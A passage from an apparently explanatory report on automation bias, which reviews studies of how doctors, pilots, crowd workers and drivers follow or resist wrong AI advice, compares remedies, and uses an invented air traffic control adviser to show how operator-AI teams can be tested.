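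The study counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. An overestimate can lead a laboratory to test a sample with too little tumour DNA and wrongly conclude that a mutation is absent.

The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, reducing the mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no countdown. But in 38 of the 560 AI-aided readings, an expert followed the AI from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side, while in 29 the AI brought an expert over to the correct side. A hospital that looked only at the average error would not see that switches to the wrong side were more common.

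The study's automation bias rate of 7% is the 38 cases as a share of all readings, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. It may therefore understate how often wrong AI advice misled pathologists. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in a quarter of the readings, for example, the 38 cases would be 27% of those. The rate could also overstate the AI's influence, because pathologists' estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI. Some of the 38 answers might have changed anyway.

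In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's original figure had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. An expert who alone would have said 20%, and who sees an AI estimate of 40%, therefore tends to end up at about 29%. This crosses the threshold, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. Controllers could similarly shorten a bad turn instead of rejecting it, and a test that recorded only whether they accepted or rejected each proposal would miss this.

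#### Wrong advice from a language model

Language models can give fluent arguments for wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

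Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given a set containing errors scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

These averages understate the effect of a bad recommendation, because three of the six cases in the flawed set contained no error. If performance on those cases stayed the same, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, which would reduce the average effect further. Because the trial had no group without AI, it cannot show whether flawed recommendations made physicians perform worse than they would have unaided or only deprived them of useful help.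 It also had no group without training, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

### What larger experiments with lay participants add

Experiments on experts are usually small, but researchers can recruit thousands of members of the public, which lets them compare several possible causes of over-reliance at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one such experiment, with 2,784 participants, as evidence that people correct an AI's errors less often when correcting takes extra effort or when they like AI.

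*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which US crowd workers saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure supposedly from an AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. Half of them only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to correct them. The researchers made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, and offered some participants a bonus if they finished in the top 10%. They then measured how well participants did on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

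People who had to enter the right figure when they disagreed with the AI made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). The extra work made them more reluctant to disagree with the AI in general, and whether that is harmful depends on how often the AI is wrong.

Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a meaningful difference. The result for the figures seems to conflict with the idea that past reliability makes people complacent, but three tables are a much shorter history than months of good advice.

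The type of error mattered far more than any of these conditions. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. They spent about 55 seconds on each figure, whether it was wrong or correct, so time spent looking is poor evidence of effective checking. A controller may similarly notice when a proposal names the wrong aircraft but not when it relies on an outdated airspace restriction.

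Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. More than half of the measured figures were wrong, which favours people who reject a lot, so this result alone doesn't justify hiring sceptics. In an invented example, a sceptic catches 80% of wrong outputs but also rejects 10% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 5%. With four errors in seven, the sceptic judges 84% of outputs correctly and the enthusiast 75%. With errors in 2% of cases, the sceptic's accuracy is 90% and the enthusiast's is 94%. Accuracy alone would then favour the enthusiast, but the sceptic may still be the better controller, since accepting a bad turn can be much worse than rejecting a good one.

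Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice, which could be right or wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

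The chance that people switched their answers after AI advice was 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they understand. People also switched more when the task was harder, when they trusted AI more and when they had done badly in practice rounds. With AI advice, people who got none of the five practice aircraft right switched over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right.

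However, switching does not by itself show over-reliance, because the measure counts people who dropped a wrong answer after good advice together with people who dropped a right answer after bad advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who follows advice than about who is harmed by it. Participants followed the human more often than the AI when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, but followed the AI more often when testing and training were described as unfinished, so they did not simply assume that the AI knew more.

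An operator who supervises a machine may never form an answer before it acts. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) tested people who watched small autonomous drones that explained their decisions. Lay participants understood 62.5% of the mission's status correctly when the drone made the right decision, but only 23% when it made the wrong one. Five domain experts also accepted a wrong action and believed a person was in the scene when nobody was there, as their situation awareness had come from the same source as the error.

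### Why results on time pressure conflict

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure increases over-reliance, although an increase would be expected because a rushed operator has less attention to spare for checking. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people depended more on automation when time was short, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which they depended on it less.

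Their results fall in between. The experts gave the AI more weight with the ten-second countdown (0.48) than without it (0.41), but the AI led them to abandon a correct judgement in 19 of 280 readings under both conditions. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Time pressure therefore seemed to make the errors worse but not more common. With only 19 cases in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in frequency. A countdown is also an imperfect substitute for a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of cases still waiting.

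One plausible reason for the conflict is that using advice does not always save time. The pathologists could read the AI's estimate at a glance, which is quicker than judging thousands of cells. But if an operator has to open another window and interpret a long explanation, acting without the system may be faster.

A controller with one alert and an AI proposal may accept the proposal because working out another solution takes too long. With two alerts open, the same controller may ignore both proposals and use a rehearsed altitude change instead. An employer that measured only the acceptance rate would conclude that over-reliance had fallen as pressure rose, even though the controller was checking fewer proposals.

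The evidence on workload is also mixed. The 1993 experiment found complacency only when people had other tasks, but Rosbach and colleagues note that later researchers have also found automation bias in people doing a single task. Some advice is hard to verify no matter how much time and attention the operator has.

### Whether experts are safer

Much of the disagreement in this research may come from who took part. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of those that found it used crowd workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them unfamiliar work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three tested experts on their own kind of task and found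 much weaker bias. The four studies that found little or none had also tested experts on work that fitted their jobs. (The breakdown of the first group adds up to ten, so the count is approximate.)

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that crowd workers lack a reason to examine the advice carefully, since they earn more by finishing quickly. This probably explains part of the difference between them and the experts, and is a good reason not to apply crowd workers' error rates to controllers. But the experts also knew more and may have found the advice easier to check, and comparing the studies cannot separate these explanations. Counting studies for and against also does not show how large the bias was, or whether the studies that found none had enough participants to detect it.

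Professionals can over-rely on AI even on tasks much like their usual work, as the airline pilots and radiologists did. Siddique also cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Experience often reduces the effect of bad advice, as it did for the radiologists, but employers cannot assume that it eliminates that effect. In the pathology experiment, experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less, while those who were more confident in their AI-aided estimates had relied on it more.

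Experts may also resist wrong advice simply because they resist advice in general. An expert who ignored all advice would get a perfect score on a test of automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find this tendency and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

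Operators can also rely on AI too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access to the model helped physicians so little. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression.

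The same problem could arise in air traffic control. With the earlier invented figure of 97% for controllers working alone, a controller who ignored the adviser would do slightly worse than one who accepted every proposal without checking it. Better controllers would reverse that comparison, but it shows why a low acceptance rate is not always good. The employer wants a controller who accepts right proposals and rejects wrong ones. Several of these studies, including Horowitz and Kahn's, mainly measure how much people follow advice in general.

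### Where field data are missing

Some evidence from medicine involves real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of computer readings of heart traces that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. These rates come from ordinary software errors. They are lower than the highest rates in laboratory studies, but high enough to harm many people.

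Large trials have also shown that AI can improve results despite over-reliance. Sánchez reports that in the Swedish MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. The trial randomised over 105,000 women, and cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI. This is much stronger evidence of overall benefit than the mammography experiment is of overall harm, but it does not show how often the lack of an AI warning led radiologists to miss cancers they would have caught alone. Sánchez points out that researchers usually make trials large enough to detect benefits but seldom large enough to detect harms.

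The evidence on current AI is thinner outside medicine. None of these AI experiments tested air traffic controllers, nuclear plant operators, drivers or weapons crews doing their normal work. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable substitute for the junior military staff who identify aircraft, but they also call for studies of people directly involved in national security. Even when they study domain experts, many researchers choose convenience over realism. Only 12 of the 41 papers in Ziadeh and Knoche's survey tested the kind of experts the system was intended for.

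Almost all of the experiments are also short. A participant who meets an error every few minutes for an hour has a very different experience from a controller who has used the adviser for a year and whose unaided skills may have changed. Studying errors in real operations would take much longer. At six alerts an hour and a 2% error rate, researchers would need over 800 hours of control-room operation to collect 100 wrong proposals, and they would then have to identify which proposals were wrong.

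## What reduces over-reliance, and how well it works

Operators skip checks because checking takes effort and a reliable system is seldom wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between effort and benefit, in which people check more when checking becomes easier or more rewarding. Designers can also prevent operators from accepting advice before they have thought about the case. With any of these approaches, operators must still accept good advice for the system to be useful.

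### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see an AI's advice first tend to judge the advice instead of the case. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think before they accept the advice. The idea comes from safety-critical work, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

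The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately chose the same ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the three forcing designs combined. The three designs did not differ significantly, so deciding first may be no better than a short delay.

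Forcing also removed only part of the harm from wrong AI advice. When the advice was wrong, participants found the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without it, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. Accuracy across all meals was about the same with and without forcing. Participants who liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so user ratings are a poor way to choose a design.

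In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 findings each showed. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's answers with the image, and eight had to enter a provisional diagnosis first. On the findings where experts usually agree, those who decided first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when it was right (94% against 96%).

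With so few participants, both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, deciding first improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than a third of cases. With an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, deciding first would lower accuracy by nearly two percentage points. It could still be worthwhile if accepting bad advice does far more damage than rejecting good advice, as it can in air traffic control.

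The radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, which is about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. Deciding first therefore seems to protect people from bad advice partly by making them ignore advice in general. These radiologists found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for the other radiologists. They did not take measurably longer, but reading times varied so much that the study could have missed a delay.

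*If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists, describes prototypes of softer versions, which ask doctors to justify a diagnosis or consider the opposite one. The usual objection is that such prompts take too much time, and it would be stronger for a controller who has only 120 seconds.

### Explanations

Explanations can make an AI's bad advice more convincing, although they are meant to help operators find its mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues had online participants judge whether reviews were positive and answer questions from a law school entrance test. Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three sets of questions. On two of them, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was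 wrong.

Vasconcelos and colleagues found a case where explanations did help. Their participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. In the largest mazes, people followed wrong advice less often when the AI's route was highlighted. In smaller mazes, highlighting made no clear difference, because people could check the answer without it. A written list of moves ("left, up, right") did not help even in the largest mazes, since following the list was almost as much work as solving the maze.

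When the researchers also coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody followed the wrong advice. Only 15 people saw that version, and the result depends on the fact that every wrong answer in the mazes came with a route that visibly broke the rules. By contrast, if the air traffic adviser draws a path based on the false assumption that an aircraft has levelled off, the path will look safe, and the error will show only in the assumed height.

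Results from doctors are less encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some received advice from GPT-4 as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, some as a list of five possible diagnoses, and some with step-by-step reasoning. Those given step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above radiologists with no AI.

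The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but their figures for wrong advice don't clearly support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and 25–31% with little or no explanation. Part of the step-by-step group's advantage came from better advice, since the model was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without it.

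The list of five clearly did harm. Radiologists followed its top suggestion 63–80% of the time when that suggestion was wrong, perhaps because a list of alternatives looks complete. These percentages are based on only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, and the wrong diagnoses were not all on the same cases across formats. Even so, a developer who wants the adviser to offer several turns should first test whether controllers stop looking for other options.

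Some experts are hard to influence with any display of an AI's recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time regardless of how its recommendation was displayed, compared with 33% when they could not see the recommendation.

### Showing how confident the system is

A confidence display shows operators which advice most needs checking, but only if the displayed confidence is lower when the system is more likely to be wrong. Bansal and colleagues' participants who received AI advice with a confidence score reached 89% accuracy on one set of reviews, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. However, every group with AI advice saw the score, so the experiment cannot show how much the score contributed. Buçinca and colleagues compared explanations with and without a confidence message and found no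 significant difference.

The strongest evidence comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of these. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

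The trial tested the two cues together, so its results don't show which one worked. Half the recommendations were also wrong, so the warning light had far more errors to flag than it would in a control room. Suppose 2% of an adviser's proposals are wrong, and it marks 10% of all its proposals as doubtful, including four fifths of the wrong ones. About one in six marked proposals would then be wrong, as would one in 225 unmarked ones. Controllers would have good reason to study the marked proposals and would probably become careless about the rest.

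The display also fails when the system is missing data and does not detect the gap. If a clearance was never entered, for example, the adviser could show full confidence in a dangerous turn. A second model given the same incomplete data would probably recommend the same turn.

### Practising with failures

Letting people see a system fail has more effect than telling them it can. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. During training, half of them saw the aid make some wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could. Those who had seen the wrong diagnoses later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, though not all of it. The experiment was too small to show that they would also make fewer wrong decisions.

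The evidence that courses about AI reduce over-reliance is weaker. Physicians in the earlier Pakistani trial had been trained in AI but still did worse when some recommendations were wrong. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a pilot study in which 185 medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then became more accurate when they used a chatbot. The study compared the same students before and after they had AI, so it does not show that the lecture helped. In aviation, *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* argues that however much theory pilots learn, they will not be able to follow an AI's reasoning unless the system also explains it.

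Practice adds no time to handling an alert. In one simulator session, a controller could see five wrong proposals, which would take about 42 hours of real work at six alerts an hour. But practice takes controllers away from the job, and its effect may fade as they go back to advice that is nearly always right. It is also likely to improve only the skill rehearsed, so a controller who has only practised rejecting bad turns may be no better at finding conflicts that the adviser never flagged.

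### Accountability and rewards

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to look at more of the evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, held students accountable for different parts of a simulated flight task. Those accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors.

In the 1998 simulator study, however, telling professional airline pilots that they would have to justify how they used the automation made no clear difference. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they were told this, made fewer errors. Airline pilots may already feel answerable enough that another reminder adds little. Careful pilots may also be more likely to feel accountable, which could explain why those pilots made fewer errors.

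Paying people for correct answers can have a similar effect. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' study, participants followed wrong advice less often when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent. The bonus in the emissions experiment may have failed because it went only to the top 10%, so one more careful check hardly changed a person's chance of winning it.

Either incentive can backfire if the employer questions rejected proposals but never accepted ones.

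### Monitoring drivers' attention

Cars that steer themselves under a driver's supervision often use a camera to follow the driver's eyes, or sensors to detect hands on the wheel. If the driver stops paying attention, the car gives a warning, which becomes more insistent if ignored. This addresses the long, uneventful periods when people are worst at monitoring.

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 76 drivers on a track using highly reliable driving automation that could not handle every obstacle. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But 28% of the drivers crashed into a stationary car or a large bag while looking at it, even though the researchers had explained the system's limits. They apparently expected the car to handle the obstacle.

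Attention monitoring therefore prevents omission errors caused by not looking at information, but not those caused by failing to understand it. An eye tracker in a control room could show that the controller looked at the third aircraft, but not that the controller realised the proposed turn led towards it. Frequent warnings would also interrupt controllers, who are already interrupted too often.

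### Where the AI comes in the workflow

Breast screening offers the best comparison of workflows because several countries have tried different ones on real patients. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI assesses the scans first and sends low-risk and intermediate-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The AI also gives the radiologists decision support as they read.

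*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial. The results bear on omission errors because they count interval cancers, which appear after a clear scan and before the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, according to Contemporary OB/GYN (2026). The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, so a large increase in missed cancers is unlikely. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of cancers, 80.5% against 73.8% (epocrates, *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial*, 2026).

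*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the PRAIM study, which followed 119 radiologists and about 460,000 women in Germany. After a radiologist called a scan clear, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area if the AI had rated the scan highly suspicious. It did so for only 0.9% of the scans in the AI group. Radiologists rejected just over half of these alerts, so they were not accepting them automatically, and the alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

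The German software also labelled more than half of all scans "normal" before anyone read them. Radiologists using the software spent a median of 16 seconds on those scans, compared with 30 on unlabelled ones. Among scans that the AI rated normal, the screening teams found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the control group, where the label was hidden. This difference could reflect over-reliance on the label. However, the figures come from only 45 cancers, and the radiologists chose which scans to read with AI, so the groups may have differed from the start.

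Other programmes have had the AI and the radiologists work separately or have shown AI marks to a single reader. The table's figures for these programmes, and for MASAI's workload, come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The review advises against averaging the trials' results because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

| Workflow | Study | Result against usual practice | Where over-reliance could arise |
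|---|---|---|---|
| AI sorts scans, then radiologists read with its support | MASAI, Sweden | 1.55 v 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000; 44% less reading | A lone radiologist skims a low-risk scan |
| One radiologist reads with AI support | AI-STREAM, South Korea | 5.70 v 5.01 cancers found per 1,000 | The radiologist misses what the AI did not mark |
| AI and radiologist read separately | ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | No worse at finding cancer than two radiologists | The meeting that settles disagreements |
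| Radiologist reads first, AI alerts on disagreement | PRAIM, Germany | 6.7 v 5.7 cancers found per 1,000 | Scans already labelled "normal" |

Separate reading protects the first judgement best, because the radiologist has no advice to follow. Alerting radiologists only when the AI disagrees keeps most of that protection and rarely interrupts them. However, *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a paper on collapsed lungs, warns that junior doctors, who gain most from correct alerts, may also suffer most from wrong ones.

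These studies measured cancers found or missed, not how often radiologists accepted wrong advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, did look for signs of over-reliance. It found that a classifier could hardly distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show whether the doctors would have caught a serious error.

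### Which remedies have the best evidence

The ranking below gives most weight to randomised tests in which the intended users received wrong advice. Remedies tested on professionals or drivers rank above those tested only on students and other volunteers.

| Rank | Remedy | Participants | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Case-by-case confidence signal with an accuracy figure | 72 physicians | Randomised, with seeded errors and a clear gain |
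| 2 | AI alerts only on disagreement | 119 radiologists | Routine work and a large gain, but not randomised |
| 3 | Deciding first | 19 veterinary radiologists | Small effect that could be chance; better support online |
| 4 | Step-by-step explanations | 101 radiologists | More accurate overall, but no fewer wrong diagnoses followed |
| 5 | Attention monitoring | 76 drivers | Kept eyes on the road but did not prevent crashes |
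| 6 | Telling people they are accountable | 25 airline pilots | No clear effect |
| 7 | Explanations that expose the error | Online participants | Strong effect in large mazes only |
| 8 | Accountability for accuracy | Students | Fewer errors, but the pilots did not confirm it |
| 9 | Practice with failures | 24 trainees in a laboratory | More checking, from one small experiment |

A remedy can rank low because nobody has tested it well rather than because it is weak. Practice with failures ranks last, but it needs few resources, carries little risk and suits the air traffic adviser well. Imposed accountability ranks higher only because researchers tested it on professionals, and those results were disappointing.

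### What fits into 120 seconds

In the invented time budget, the controller needs 90 seconds to handle one proposal and the aircraft needs 30 seconds to turn. That uses all of the 120-second warning, so the controller has time for an independent decision only if it replaces part of the existing work. Suppose the controller needs 45 seconds to work out a solution.

| Way of working | Controller's seconds | With the turn | Fits? |
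|---|---|---|---|
| Check the adviser's proposal | 10 + 45 + 15 + 20 = 90 | 120 | Just |
| Find a solution, then check the adviser's in full | 10 + 45 + 45 + 15 + 20 = 135 | 165 | No |
| Find a solution; adviser objects only if it predicts a conflict | 10 + 45 + 15 + 20 = 90 | 120 | Just |
| Find separate solutions to two simultaneous conflicts | 10 + 45 + 45 + 20 + 20 = 140 | 170 | No |

The third row copies the German workflow. The controller enters a planned turn, and the adviser responds only if it detects a problem. This loses most of the time the adviser was meant to save, because the controller first solves every conflict alone. German radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on scans that triggered the safety net, but a controller who received an objection would have no time to reconsider and would have to go straight to the drilled change of height.

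A longer warning would give the controller time to make a full independent decision. The adviser could highlight the two aircraft 180 seconds ahead and withhold its proposal until 120 seconds. The controller would have a solution after 55 seconds, just before the proposal appeared, and would finish the check and the radio call with 10 seconds to spare. But earlier predictions bring more false alarms, and each conflict would occupy the controller for longer. At six random alerts an hour, the chance of another alert arriving while the controller was still handling the first would rise from about 14% to 21%.

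The employer could therefore ask for an independent decision only when the adviser detects a conflict at least 165 seconds ahead and no other alert is open. For shorter warnings, the remedies must not add a step. The display can draw predicted paths on the radar, show assumed heights beside measured ones and mark doubtful proposals. Controllers can also practise rejecting bad proposals in the simulator. When two alerts are open, the drilled response is still the safer choice.

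## How to test an operator and an AI system together

A developer can measure how often an AI adviser is wrong without involving operators, but must test it with controllers to find out how many of its errors would reach the aircraft. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) point out in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testers have concentrated on the technical system and neglected its integration with operators, though that integration may affect how well the system performs.

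To test an operator and an AI system together, an organisation chooses what to measure, recruits people like the future users and builds scenarios in which the AI sometimes fails. It then compares the pair's performance with that of the operator alone and the AI alone, analyses the results and decides whether the system is good enough. All figures for the air traffic adviser below are invented.

### Choosing what to measure

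The most important result is whether the aircraft stay apart. Testers also measure what controllers know, how hard they are working and what they expect from the adviser, because a controller can keep aircraft apart by luck, and testers cannot tell from a loss of separation alone what caused it.

In the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT), developed by Mica Endsley, testers freeze a traffic simulation at a moment the controller cannot predict, blank the screens and ask questions. They might ask what height the northern aircraft is passing, whether it is climbing as fast as the AI adviser assumes, and which two aircraft will come closest in the next two minutes. These questions test perception, understanding and anticipation, and the testers check the answers against the simulator's records. A controller who approves a good proposal but cannot answer any of the questions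 probably did not know that it was good.

SAGAT works only in a simulator, and freezing the simulation to ask questions disrupts the timing of any conflict in progress. Repeated questions about altitude may also teach controllers to watch altitude. SAGAT is best used in separate runs from those that measure controllers' response times.

The usual questionnaire for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, the controller rates its mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and how well they think they did, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The simplest overall score is the average, but testers should report all six ratings. If a controller rates time pressure at 90 and physical demand at 10, the average hides the rating that matters most in a 120-second task. Testers should also give the questionnaire immediately after a scenario with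 two alerts, because the controller may remember the workload less clearly after a quiet half-hour. A low score can mean that the controller accepted every proposal without checking it.

Testers can check whether operators understand the AI by asking them to predict what it will do. For example, they might pause a simulation when a pilot has just received permission to climb but nobody has entered it into the system. They then ask the controller what the AI adviser will propose next and whether the proposal will be safe. A controller who understands the adviser will expect a proposal based on the old altitude. The National Academies committee lists prediction tasks, interviews and asking people to think aloud among the ways to assess understanding.

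The same committee found that questionnaires on trust had multiplied, and that researchers still needed to establish how reliable and valid the competing versions were. More basically, nobody can tell whether a trust score of 5.8 out of 7 is too high or too low without comparing it with the system's performance. One way to do this is to ask controllers how many of the next 100 proposals they expect to be right in clear weather, and how many in storms. If they answer 95 for both, but the adviser's record is 99 in clear weather and 85 in storms, they trust it slightly too little in clear weather and far too much in storms, which a single question about trust would not reveal.

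The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office advises testers to combine measures of behaviour with surveys and interviews in its guide to testing how people work with AI. The simulator's log may show that a controller accepted a wrong turn. The controller may then report feeling rushed in the survey, and explain in the interview that they assumed the adviser knew about the climb. Interviews are weaker evidence of what people did, as the airline pilots' false memories in the 1998 simulator study showed.

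### Two rates of reliance

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures of how far people follow advice. The switch fraction is how often people change their initial answer to the AI's, and the weight of advice is how far they move an estimate towards the AI's. Neither measure shows whether people were right to follow the advice.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that do. The person answers alone, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people adopt right advice after an initial error, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice:

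RAIR = initial errors corrected by adopting right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

RSR = right answers kept against wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

An operator who always judged the advice correctly would score 1 on both.

Suppose twelve air traffic controllers each solve 20 difficult conflicts. An AI adviser proposes a solution to each conflict, and the testers have made five of the 20 proposals wrong. A solution is right if it keeps the aircraft apart.

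| Controller's first solution | Adviser's proposal | Cases | Final solution right | Final solution wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

RAIR is 21/30, or 70%, and RSR is 40/50, or 80%. The controllers over-relied on the adviser in ten cases and under-relied on it in nine.

In the 80 cases where only the controller or only the adviser was right, the controllers switched to the adviser's solution 31 times (39%). Another group could also switch 31 times but adopt right advice only six times and wrong advice 25 times. Its RAIR would be 20% and its RSR 50%, but its switch fraction would be the same as the first group's.

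A test should measure both relative self-reliance (RSR), which is how often people keep a correct answer when the AI's advice is wrong, and relative AI reliance (RAIR), which is how often they correct a wrong answer by switching to the AI's correct advice. Both are necessary because a design change can raise one and lower the other. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an experiment in which 126 people classified images, explanations shown with confidence scores raised RSR but reduced RAIR. Measuring only over-reliance would have shown the improvement and missed the decline.

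The rates exclude cases where the controller and the adviser were both right, because nobody can tell whether a controller who already had the right solution relied on the adviser. They also exclude the ten cases where both were wrong. Schemmer and colleagues leave these out because reaching a right answer from two wrong ones is more collaboration than reliance. These cases still matter for safety, and all ten ended badly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, treats the two rates as one of three main approaches and notes that research on their validity across fields is still limited.

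Asking controllers to record a first answer before they see the advice may reduce the over-reliance the test is meant to measure, because deciding first is one of the remedies for it. This step also does not fit into 120 seconds. The testers could stop the clock while controllers enter a first solution, then run separate sessions in real time and record only whether controllers accepted wrong proposals.

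### Recruiting representative users

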